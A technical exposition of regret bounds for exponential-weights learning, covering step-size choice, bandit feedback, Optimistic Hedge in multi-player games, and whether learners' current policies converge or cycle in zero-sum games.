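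As A grows, the luckiest total approaches √(2 ln A) standard deviations above the mean, or √(T ln A/2). This matches the upper bound including the constant, which the textbook calls extremely rare. The limit requires both A and T to be large. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves an explicit version for finite A and T, but its formula is useful only for very large A. At T = 10,000, it is negative until A reaches tens of thousands.

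The table compares these numbers for T = 10,000.

| Actions A | Best η (entropy) | Bound with entropy | Bound with squared distance | Average regret under fair coins, any learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 59 | 50 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 107 | 150 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 186 | 1,580 | 162 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105 | 263 | 50,000 | 243 |

With a million actions and 10,000 rounds, the squared-distance bound is useless because it exceeds 10,000, the most anyone can lose. It is slightly better than the entropy bound when there are only two actions.

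The lower bound assumes that the payoffs can be anything. When actions share structure, their payoffs are related, and a learner may be able to use this. For example, each action might be a path through a graph, with a payoff equal to the sum over its edges. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) cites earlier work on one family of graphs for which the entropy update is worse than the best algorithm by a factor of $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the problem. Payoffs in self-play are also more predictable than coin tosses because opponents change their policies gradually, and this permits larger steps.

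### Payoffs larger than 1

In a Markov game, the Q-values can be as large as H. Dividing the payoffs by H brings them back to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplying η by H leaves every update unchanged. So the best step and the bound become

$$\eta=\frac1H\sqrt{\frac{8\ln A}{T}},\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(T)\le H\sqrt{\frac{T\ln A}{2}}.$$

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for payoffs up to a known maximum, with a constant about 2.8 times as large.

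For H = 20, with ten actions and 10,000 rounds, η falls to 0.0021 and the bound rises to 2,146. Without rescaling, the step size is 20 times too large and the bound is about ten times higher, at 21,500. Only the range of the payoffs matters, since adding the same constant to every action's payoff doesn't change the policy. If a player's Q-values at some state always lie between 15 and 17, the player can use the step size for a range of 2 at that state.

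### When T is unknown

The formula for η requires T, which a learner often doesn't know. The step chosen for 10,000 rounds, η = 0.043, gives a regret bound of about 5,400 after a million rounds, while a step chosen for a million rounds would give 1,073. With any fixed η, the bound eventually grows in proportion to T.

The doubling trick is one remedy when T is unknown. The learner divides the game into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds and starts each block from the uniform policy, with the best η for that block's length. In each block, the block's best action does at least as well as the best action overall, so the total regret is at most the sum of the blocks' regrets. The bounds on these regrets form a geometric series whose sum is at most 3.4 times the bound for known T. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the sum is 291.

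The more elegant remedy is to shrink the step as play goes on. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, quote a bound for the learner that applies its current step to the whole history, as follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) does. For any decreasing sequence of steps,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

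With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln A/t}$, each part of the regret bound is at most ½√(T ln A), because the sum of 1/√t over the first T rounds is less than 2√T. The total is √(T ln A), only √2 times the bound when T is known in advance. This total bounds the regret at every round T, and with ten actions it is about 152 at round 10,000.

On easy problems, the shrinking step can give far lower regret than the fixed one. Suppose again that one of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. With a fixed step of η = 0.043, the learner's regret is 54 after 10,000 rounds, and a fixed step tuned for a million rounds would give ten times that regret. The shrinking step starts at about 3, so the learner finds the good action within a few rounds, and its total regret is about 1.8 however long the game lasts.

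Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a version of this for random payoffs. If the payoff vectors are independent draws from one distribution and the best action is better than every other by at least Δ on average, the learner with the shrinking step has regret at most (4 ln A + 25)/Δ against that action, for any T. The fixed step and the doubling trick do not have this property. But with ten actions and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 342, which is lower than √(T ln A) only after about 51,000 rounds.

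The result is a reason for some caution about the formula for η. The fixed step, the doubling trick and the shrinking step all have worst-case regret of order √(T ln A), and the worst-case analysis alone gives no reason to expect such large differences between them on easy problems.

### Why mirror descent can fail with a changing step

The bound for shrinking steps applies to FTRL, but mirror descent with the same steps can have regret proportional to T, as in the example with the switch at round 10,000. The proof above shows where the argument fails for mirror descent.

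With a changing step, the divergences no longer cancel. Round t contributes $(D(u,x_t)-D(u,x_{t+1}))/\eta_t$, so summing over rounds leaves each $D(u,x_t)$ with the weight $1/\eta_t-1/\eta_{t-1}$, which is positive when the steps shrink. We can then bound the sum only if $D(u,x_t)$ stays below some fixed number, but the KL divergence has no upper limit. FTRL avoids the problem because it measures every policy's divergence from the uniform policy.

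Orabona and Pál prove the failure in *Scale-Free Online Learning* (2016; journal version 2018), using a switch like the one at round 10,000, placed after the first third of the rounds. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt t$, mirror descent then has regret of at least T/6 for every T of 120 or more.

The argument for mirror descent holds again if the regulariser has a bounded divergence, as squared distance and the smoothed entropy from the previous section do. It also holds with the stabilised update of Fang and colleagues, whose regret bound contains only the starting distance, ln A, divided by the last step size.

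Orabona and Pál also construct an FTRL learner that doesn't need to know T or the size of the payoffs. It sets its step from the payoffs it has seen so far, and multiplying all payoffs by a constant doesn't change its decisions. Its regret bound is loose. For payoffs up to 1, the bound is 13.3√(T ln A), about 19 times the bound for a learner that knows both T and the payoff size.

### Bandit feedback

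Under bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate the payoffs it doesn't see. The standard method is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes. Exp3 uses the losses ℓ(a) = 1 − Q(a). After drawing an action a from its policy x, the learner estimates that action's loss as ℓ(a)/x(a) and every other action's loss as 0. It then runs the entropy update on these estimates.

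Dividing the observed loss by the action's probability corrects for how rarely the learner tries that action. If the learner plays an action with probability 0.1 and the loss is 0.5, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The average estimate equals the true loss for every action.

Hoeffding's lemma is of little use for numbers with such a wide range, so the proof replaces it with the inequality $e^{-z}\le1-z+z^2/2$, which holds for z ≥ 0. The error in round t is then at most

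$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_a x_t(a)\,\hat\ell_t(a)^2,$$

where $\hat\ell_t$ is the vector of estimates. If the learner plays action a, the sum equals $\ell_t(a)^2/x_t(a)$. This is large for a rare action, but it occurs only with probability $x_t(a)$. On average the sum is therefore $\sum_a\ell_t(a)^2$, which is at most A. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta AT}{2},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln A}{AT}},\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\le\sqrt{2AT\ln A}.$$

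This bound is on expected regret, averaged over the learner's own random draws, so the regret in any one run can exceed it.

Estimating losses is safer than estimating payoffs here because the update exponentiates the estimates. If the learner plays an action that has probability 0.001 and receives a payoff of 1, the estimated payoff is 1,000, and even with η = 0.0068 the update would multiply that action's weight by nearly 900. An estimated loss of 1,000 would only make the action rarer. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) proves a version of the inequality that divides each squared estimate by $1+\eta\hat\ell_t(a)$, so a single observation never adds more than 1 to the bound, however rare the action was.

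The number of actions matters much more when the learner sees only one of the A payoffs in each round. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.0068 and the regret bound is 679, compared with 0.043 and 107 under full feedback. The learner needs 400,000 rounds to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.011 per round, which full feedback achieves in 10,000. If the learner doesn't know T, it can use $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln A/(At)}$ with the running totals of its estimates, but the constant in the bound is worse.

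Exp3 is optimal up to a logarithmic term in the number of actions, according to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019). *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) credits Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck with showing in 2009 that the best achievable regret is of order √(AT). Mirror descent reaches this rate with Tsallis entropy instead of negative entropy as the regulariser. The improvement is a factor of √ln A, which is 1.5 for ten actions and 3.7 for a million.

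## What happens to the bound when every player learns at once?

If all m players of a repeated matrix game use the entropy update under full feedback, the single-learner bound applies to each, and average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with an error of at most √(ln A/(2T)).

This baseline allows for opponents who reverse the payoffs from one round to the next. Opponents who learn with small steps don't do that, because a player's payoffs depend only on the other players' policies and change slowly when those policies do. The plain entropy update can't exploit this. Xi Chen and Binghui Peng proved in 2020 that its regret can grow like √T even when two players with two actions each use it against each other. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, conclude that faster rates require a forecast.

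### Forecasting the next payoffs

A learner that knew $Q_t$ before choosing $x_t$ would have regret at most ln A/η. The ηT/8 term in the single-learner bound would disappear, so the learner could use a large step size.

In self-play, the last payoff vector is a good guess at the next one. The optimistic update counts it twice, once as history and once as a forecast:

$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\eta\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t}Q_s(a)+Q_t(a)\Big)\Big).$$

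This update multiplies each probability in $x_t$ by $e^{\eta(2Q_t(a)-Q_{t-1}(a))}$ and then normalises. It subtracts the old forecast $Q_{t-1}$, adds the true payoff $Q_t$, and adds $Q_t$ again as the new forecast. It is usually called Optimistic Hedge. Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan brought the idea into online learning in 2013, and Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, trace it to a 1980 method for finding saddle points.

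### The variation inequality

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, isolated the property that makes the forecast useful, which they call "regret bounded by variation in utilities". For player i with the update above, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|Q_{i,t}-Q_{i,t-1}\|_\infty^2-\frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_{i,t}-x_{i,t-1}\|_1^2.$$

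The first term is the usual penalty for starting far from the best action. The second adds up squared forecast errors, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest error for any action. The third is negative and lowers the bound more the further the player's own policy moved, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities.

To derive the last two terms, let $y_t$ be the policy the player would have chosen in round t if it had known $Q_t$. Apart from the loss due to forecast error, the player's regret is at most ln A/η minus the sum over rounds of $\frac{1}{2\eta}(\|x_t-y_t\|_1^2+\|x_t-y_{t-1}\|_1^2)$. A forecast error shifts the policy by at most η times that error, and the resulting loss is at most the shift times the error, or η times the squared error. The negative term follows from the triangle inequality, because the subtracted terms for the distances from $x_{t-1}$ to $y_{t-1}$ and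 from $y_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ add up to at least $\frac{1}{4\eta}\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_1^2$.

The plain update doesn't satisfy the inequality. The second term of its regret bound contains the size of $Q_t$, while the optimistic bound has only the change in $Q_t$. Optimistic mirror descent, which uses the same forecast with other regularisers, satisfies the inequality with 1/(8η) in the last term and the largest starting divergence in place of ln A.

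### How the movement terms cancel the variation

Player i's payoffs change only when the other players move, and by no more than the sum of their movements. Squaring a sum of m − 1 movements costs a factor of at most m − 1 compared with summing the squares. Each player's movement also appears in the bounds of m − 1 others. Adding up the inequalities for all players therefore gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\le\frac{m\ln A}{\eta}+\Big(\eta(m-1)^2-\frac{1}{4\eta}\Big)\sum_i\sum_t\|x_{i,t}-x_{i,t-1}\|_1^2.$$

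At η = 1/(2(m−1)) the bracket is zero, and the total regret is at most 2m(m−1) ln A however long the game lasts. For two players with ten actions, η is ½ and the total is at most 9.2. With the cautious step size for 10,000 rounds, 0.043, the bound on the total is 215. The players can use different algorithms, provided each satisfies the inequality with suitable constants.

In two-player zero-sum games, a bound on the sum of the two regrets is enough, because the error of the averaged strategies depends only on that sum. With η = ½, the two players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most 9.2/T.

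In other games, a small sum of regrets isn't enough, because the error of average play as a CCE is the largest player's regret divided by T, and regrets can be negative. In the earlier example of matching pennies, player 1 loses all 100 rounds and has a regret of 50. Player 2 wins all 100 rounds, where a constant action would have won 50, so its regret is −50 and the total is zero. Each player shows heads half the time, so the averaged strategies are the Nash equilibrium. But the joint average play is far from a CCE, since player 1 would gain ½ per round by always showing heads.

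### From T^(1/4) to log T

To bound one player's regret, Syrgkanis and colleagues give up the negative term and use the fact that no policy moves by more than 2η per round. The forecast errors then add at most 4η³(m−1)²T to the regret. With $\eta=(m-1)^{-1/2}T^{-1/4}$, each player's regret is at most

$$(\ln A+4)\sqrt{m-1}\;T^{1/4}.$$

With two players, ten actions and a million rounds, η is 0.032 and the bound is 199, compared with 1,073 for the baseline. The same paper includes a simulated auction with four bidders and four items, using plain and optimistic updates with η = 0.1. The optimistic bidders had much lower regret, and their bids stayed steady while the plain learners' bids followed a sawtooth pattern.

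Assuming that every opponent moves as far as it can in every round is pessimistic. Daskalakis and colleagues replace the movement credit with one for the spread of the payoffs. In the version that Dagan and colleagues use, for η up to 1/8,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta}{3}\sum_t\mathrm{Var}_{x_t}(Q_t-Q_{t-1})-\frac{\eta}{3}\sum_t\mathrm{Var}_{x_t}(Q_{t-1}),$$

where Var is the variance across actions drawn from the player's current policy. If the first sum is at most half the second plus some number B, regret is at most ln A/η + 2ηB/3. Everything then depends on whether payoffs change little from round to round compared with how much they differ between actions.

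According to Dagan and colleagues, a small oscillation of frequency ω changes a player's regret at a rate proportional to ½ − cos ω. Oscillations with a period longer than six rounds therefore lower regret, because the forecast is mostly right, and those with a shorter period raise it.

So the proof has to rule out fast oscillations. Daskalakis and colleagues do this by taking differences of the payoff sequence, then differences of those differences, and so on. Payoffs influence policies only through the step size, so each differencing brings in another factor of roughly mη, which shrinks the differences. Fast oscillations don't shrink this way; if payoffs reverse every round, each differencing doubles the swings. After about log T differencings, the bound on the differences is so small that any fast oscillation in the payoffs must be negligible over the whole game. With η = 1/(C m log⁴T),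 where C is a constant, each player's regret is of order m log A log⁴T.

The function log⁴T grows more slowly than any positive power of T, but even if every constant were 1, it would exceed √T until about 200 billion rounds. In fact, Yorulmaz and Basar describe the constant C as very large.

Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, removed three of the four logarithms without changing the algorithm. For η up to a constant over √m,

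$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+C+C\eta T\,e^{-c/(\sqrt m\,\eta)}.$$

Up to constants, self-play multiplies the single-learner term ηT/8 by a factor that is exponentially small in 1/η, so the step size η can be far larger than 1/√T. With η of order 1/(√m log T), this term stays bounded and regret is of order √m log A log T.

### Can the step stay constant?

Players still need to know T to set a step size that depends on log T. In a second paper, *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Ha (2026) proved that the regret of Optimistic Hedge with a suitable constant step size stays within a fixed bound for every T. The proof doesn't show how that bound depends on m and A.

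Dagan and colleagues showed that the regret bound depends on whether the game has two players or more. With two players, any η up to c/A keeps each player's regret below ln A/η + η, which is of order A log A at the largest allowed step. With three or more players, for every small enough constant step there is a game in which some player's regret reaches $2^{\Omega(mA)}$. Unless the step is exponentially small, that player's regret grows in proportion to T.

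The losing player in their three-player game is an observer, whose payoffs depend on player 1 and who influences nobody. Suppose its actions form two groups, and the advantage of the first group over the second cycles through α, 0, −α, 0. In the third round of each cycle, the observer still favours the first group because of the first round, although that group is now worse. It loses about ηα²/4 per cycle, whereas always playing either group would break even.

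Two slow learners do not easily produce such a fast cycle, so Dagan and colleagues give players 1 and 2 a chain of blocks of eight actions. The first block oscillates slowly, and each later block responds to the square of the one before, which doubles the frequency. About log₂(1/η) blocks shorten the period to four rounds, which is why the regret can be exponential in the number of actions.

The result is compatible with Ha's logarithmic bound, whose last term also grows linearly in T when η is fixed, though with a tiny coefficient. Shrinking η as T grows limits this growth.

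### Slowing down a player who is ahead

A step size that responds to the player's own regret avoids the barrier. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) introduced this idea in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* to deal with negative regret, before anyone had found the barrier. If the total regret has an upper limit, one player's regret can be large only if another's is very negative, so the algorithm makes a player with very negative regret learn more slowly.

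Yorulmaz and Basar, who carry the rule over to Markov games, write it out. Let R(a) be η times the player's cumulative regret against action a, with the last round counted twice. The player uses the probabilities x(a) ∝ exp(λR(a)), where λ maximises

$$(\alpha-1)\ln\lambda+\ln\sum_a e^{\lambda R(a)}\qquad\text{over } 0<\lambda\le 1,$$

and α is of order log²A. The effective step is ηλ. As long as some action has a regret near zero or above, λ is 1 and the rule is ordinary Optimistic Hedge. When the player is far ahead of every fixed action, setting the derivative to zero gives λ = (α−1)/(−⟨x, R⟩), so the step shrinks in inverse proportion to the lead. Each player's regret is of order m log²A log T. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) extends the method to a broad class of regularisers.

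In August and September 2026, two groups independently proved explicit regret bounds that don't depend on T. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, obtained regret of order m²¹ log⁴A, though they didn't try to optimise the exponent 21. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, obtained regret of order m³ log²A. Both papers replace the one-round forecast with a higher-order one, which extrapolates from trends in past payoffs and becomes more elaborate as the number of players grows. Extrapolating directly could magnify oscillations by a factor of up to $2^m$, so Liu and colleagues smooth the payoffs with moving averages, which cuts the factor to at most e ≈ 2.72.

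Shortly afterwards, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, proved a bound of 96√m(2 + ln A) with a one-round forecast and the fixed step η = 1/(32√m). Their algorithm, which isn't mirror descent, weights each action by its cumulative advantage over the player's own policy, then multiplies this weight by the last payoff instead of adding that payoff to the running total. The √m comes from measuring changes in play by the square roots of the probabilities. In that measure, the squared change in the opponents' joint play is at most the sum of their individual squared changes, which removes one of the two factors of m − 1 in the cancellation argument above.

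Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, reached the same rate in November by keeping Optimistic Hedge and changing only its step:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta^2+(\hat R_t/\Lambda)^2}},\qquad \beta=128\sqrt m,\quad \Lambda=16(1+\ln A).$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the player's soft regret, which compares the player with the best fixed policy after a KL penalty for distance from uniform. Ordinary regret compares the player with the best single action. Ha and Luo show that if the formula uses ordinary regret, regret can grow in proportion to T. Small probabilities on bad actions add to the regret, which shrinks the step, and the smaller step keeps those probabilities from falling. With soft regret, every player's regret is at most 5120√m ln A. ChatGPT 6 Pro produced the first version of the proof, which Ha and Luo reorganised.

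The table lists each method's step size and regret bound. Where the constants are explicit, it also gives the bound's value for two players, ten actions and a million rounds.

| Method | Step size η | Regret of each player | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy update without forecast | √(8 ln A/T) | √(T ln A/2) | 1,073 |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | (m−1)^(−1/2) T^(−1/4) | (ln A + 4) √(m−1) T^(1/4) | 199 |
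| Daskalakis and colleagues | 1/(C m log⁴T) | order m log A log⁴T | – |
| Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina | order 1/m in m, smaller for a player far ahead | order m log²A log T | – |
| Ha; Dagan and colleagues | c/(√m log T) | order √m log A log T | over 390,000 |
| Dagan and colleagues, two players | c/A | order A log A | – |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | 1/(32√m) | 96 √m (2 + ln A) | 584 |
| Ha and Luo | at most 1/(128√m) | 5120 √m ln A | 16,700 |

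The best known dependence on T, m and A together is √m log A, and Ha and Luo leave open whether anyone can improve it. At a million rounds, though, the oldest of the fast bounds is the smallest, and the bound of Soleymani and Piliouras drops below it only after about 74 million rounds. I read the later entries as results about growth rates, not as advice on setting η in a game of ordinary length. For example, with two players and ten actions, Ha and Luo's step size starts at 0.0055 and halves only when the soft regret reaches about 16,600 in either direction.

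### What if an opponent leaves the protocol?

The fast bounds assume that every player follows the algorithm. Two optimistic learners playing matching pennies with η = ½ have a total regret of at most 2.8 at any horizon. If player 2 instead alternates heads and tails, player 1's forecast is wrong in every round, and its regret reaches about 1,770 after 10,000 rounds. The plain entropy update with the cautious step for two actions, 0.024, would have had a regret of about 29. The difference comes partly from the larger step and partly from the forecast. For the same small η, an optimistic learner loses about three times as fast as a plain one when payoffs reverse every round.

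Syrgkanis and colleagues add a safeguard that works for any algorithm with the variation inequality. The player adds up the squared changes in its payoffs. Whenever the sum reaches a budget, the player doubles the budget, restarts the algorithm, and lowers the step in inverse proportion to the budget's square root. In the example, the changes add 1 to the sum per round, so after 10,000 rounds the step has fallen from ½ to about 0.005. With an initial step of $T^{-1/4}$, regret is of order $T^{1/4}$ if every player uses the safeguarded algorithm and √T against any opponents, up to logarithmic factors.

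Later safeguards interfere less. Soleymani and Piliouras's safeguard never changes the step in self-play, and against arbitrary opponents it adds 21√(T(2 + ln A)) to the bound. With ten actions and a million rounds, that term is about 44,000, or 41 times the baseline. Ha and Luo's method needs no separate safeguard, because a large positive soft regret shrinks the step just as a large negative one does. Its bound against arbitrary opponents is also of order √(T log A).

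### Bandit feedback

All the fast rates above require each player to see the exact expected payoff of every action against the opponents' current probabilities. If both players of matching pennies toss fair coins, those expected payoffs stay at (½, ½). But the payoffs against the coin actually shown switch at random between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so last round's payoffs don't help predict the next round's.

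Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that beating √T under bandit feedback is impossible in the worst case, even in self-play. In a game where the opponents' actions make no difference, for example, the player still has to learn from noisy samples which of its actions is better, and slow-moving opponents don't help with that.

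Faster rates are possible in particular games. Ito and colleagues prove bounds for two-player zero-sum games that depend on the game's payoffs. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) does not assume self-play and shows that mirror descent with Tsallis entropy can have regret of order log T against any opponent, if the game has a pure equilibrium in which every deviation is strictly worse. This regret is measured against a weaker benchmark, the payoff that a player can guarantee with one fixed action. That guarantee is zero in matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) instead studies regret against the payoff at a Nash equilibrium, which is ½ per round in matching pennies.

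## Do the learners' current policies settle, or do they cycle?

The regret bounds so far apply to average play. The averaged strategies can be a Nash equilibrium even if the policies in use never come near it, as in the earlier four-round cycle of matching pennies. A guarantee about the average therefore doesn't help anyone who deploys only the final policy.

Averaging policies is easy when each is a table of probabilities, but averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average their action probabilities. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for the recent interest in last-iterate convergence, in which the policies currently in use approach an equilibrium. Progress is usually measured by the duality gap, the sum of what each of the two players could gain by changing only their own policy. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Some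 theorems show only that the smallest gap so far goes to zero, which is useful only if one can identify the round in which that gap occurred.

### Plain mirror descent moves away from equilibrium

Take a zero-sum matrix game with a fully mixed equilibrium (x\*, y\*), in which both players give every action a positive probability. Both players run the entropy update with the same η. The regret proof showed that player 1's KL divergence from any fixed policy, here x\*, changes in one round by

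$$D(x^*,x_{t+1})-D(x^*,x_t)=\ln Z_t-\eta\langle Q_t,x^*\rangle .$$

There, Hoeffding's lemma bounded $\ln Z_t$ from above. Jensen's inequality bounds it from below. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\ln Z_t=\ln\sum_a x_t(a)\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)}\ \ge\ \eta\langle Q_t,x_t\rangle .$$

So player 1's divergence rises by at least $\eta\,(u(x_t,y_t)-u(x^*,y_t))$, where u is player 1's expected payoff. Player 2's payoff is −u, so its divergence rises by at least $\eta\,(u(x_t,y^*)-u(x_t,y_t))$. Adding the two gives

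$$\text{rise in the summed divergence}\ \ge\ \eta\,\big(u(x_t,y^*)-u(x^*,y_t)\big)=0 .$$

The right side is zero because the equilibrium is fully mixed. Player 1 uses all its actions at the equilibrium, so they all earn the same against $y^*$, and $u(x_t,y^*)$ equals the value of the game for any $x_t$. Similarly, $u(x^*,y_t)$ equals the value of the game for any $y_t$. The summed divergence therefore never falls. It stays the same only if each player's actions all have equal payoffs, in which case the players are already at an equilibrium.

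Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this result, and Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, found it independently. If the players use different step sizes, the proof works after dividing each player's divergence by its own η. Cheung also shows that with fixed steps the divergence grows without limit. So for any positive threshold, there is a round after which at least one action's probability is always below that threshold, though not necessarily the same action's each time. If the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small, at least two probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover infinitely often.

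A smaller η slows the rise in summed divergence but does not reverse it. The proof applies to each round separately, so it also holds if both players shrink η together. By Hoeffding's lemma, the summed divergence rises by at most η²/4 per round. With η = √(8 ln A/T), the total rise over T rounds is at most 2 ln A.

In a run of matching pennies with η = 0.1, player 1 starts slightly off equilibrium, showing heads with probability 0.6, while player 2 shows heads with probability 0.5. The first update leaves player 1's policy unchanged, because heads and tails give it the same expected payoff. Player 2, who wants the coins to differ, lowers its probability of heads to 0.495. The second update lowers it to 0.490 and barely changes player 1's policy. The table shows later policies from this run at intervals of roughly a quarter of a cycle.

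| Updates | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Summed KL divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 95 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.026 |
| 127 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.028 |

The players' current policies cycle around the equilibrium and drift outward, because each update is like a step along the tangent to a circle, which always ends slightly outside it. The swings in their policies reach 0.9 after about 1,600 rounds and 0.99 after about 3,000. An opponent who knew player 1's policy at the 0.99 peak could hold player 1 to 0.01 per round instead of ½. Yet the regret bounds guarantee that the players' average strategies over those 3,000 rounds have a duality gap of at most about 0.03.

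### The cycle in continuous time

If η shrinks towards zero and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/η, the outward drift disappears. The gap in Jensen's inequality is of order η² per round, so its total over 1/η rounds is of order η. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies this limit for follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) and proves that in games with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

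With negative entropy, the summed divergence is now exactly constant, which keeps the path away from the boundary. The motion also preserves volume in the space of differences between actions' accumulated payoffs, so a set of starting points with positive volume can never shrink to a single point. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that the path is recurrent for almost every starting point.

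In this limit, a player's total regret never exceeds a constant, whatever the opponents do. With negative entropy as the regulariser and a uniform starting policy, the constant is ln A. This guarantee is better than any discrete-time learner has against arbitrary opponents, but the policies still cycle forever. They also cycle when the players use different regularisers, and in networks of players who play zero-sum games in pairs.

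Without a fully mixed equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. (In congestion games, where interests largely align, large steps can also prevent settling.)

### Optimistic updates can settle, but sometimes very slowly

The optimistic update, which counts the latest payoffs twice, reverses the drift. Close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, with distance measured in log odds, the plain update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η²/4 each round. The optimistic update multiplies it by (1 + √(1 − η²))/2, which is roughly 1 − η²/4. Cutting the squared distance a hundredfold takes about 1,800 rounds with η = 0.1 and 66 with η = 0.5. A larger step is therefore an advantage here up to a point, but above η ≈ 1.15 the optimistic update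 spirals outwards too.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that Optimistic Hedge converges in zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium if the step size is small enough. In 2021, Wei and colleagues found a linear rate: the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round, but that factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

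No proof can remove this dependence, as Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. Their counterexample has two actions per player and a small parameter δ, and player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses. If player 1 chooses action 1, it loses ½ + δ when player 2 chooses action 1 and ½ when player 2 chooses action 2. If player 1 chooses action 2, it loses 0 or 1, respectively. At the equilibrium, player 1 almost always plays action 1, and player 2 plays action 1 slightly less than half the time.

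From a uniform start, player 2 soon moves towards action 2, which drives player 1 to action 1. Action 1 now earns player 2 at most δ more per round, so player 2 takes of order 1/(ηδ) rounds to return to it, during which action 1 builds up a lead in player 1's running totals. When player 2 passes its equilibrium probability, player 1 should start playing action 2 a little more, but the lead takes about another 1/(ηδ) rounds to disappear, and meanwhile player 2 overshoots. The duality gap is then still above a constant that does not depend on δ. After that the players start another, smaller loop.

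In simulations with δ = 0.01, player 1's probability of action 1 came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step therefore has no bound on the gap that depends only on T and the numbers of actions and goes to zero as T grows. The same holds for optimistic FTRL with squared distance, Tsallis entropy or the log barrier. Optimistic mirror descent with squared distance does have such a bound. In every zero-sum matrix game, its gap falls at least as fast as 1/√T, times a factor that grows polynomially with the number of actions.

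The difference comes from the projection, which in the earlier two-action test discarded old losses that FTRL kept. Cai and colleagues call this property forgetfulness. Negative entropy has the better regret bound when there are many actions, but it lacks this property. A shrinking step probably doesn't help, since smaller steps take even longer to erase an old lead. Cai and colleagues conjecture this, and in their simulations an adaptive step gave smaller loops that took more rounds to finish.

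Other algorithms converge faster than 1/√T. With full feedback, the best known methods shrink the gap of the current policies at a rate of 1/t, according to Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), which studies another variant of multiplicative weights, notes that nobody fully understands the best attainable rate even for these games.

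### An entropy bonus pulls the policies inwards

The other fix is to add an entropy bonus. This changes the game, and the players look for an equilibrium of the new game, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 as the quantal response equilibrium. When the bonus has weight τ > 0, a zero-sum matrix game has exactly one such equilibrium, in which each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q is computed against the opponent's equilibrium policy.

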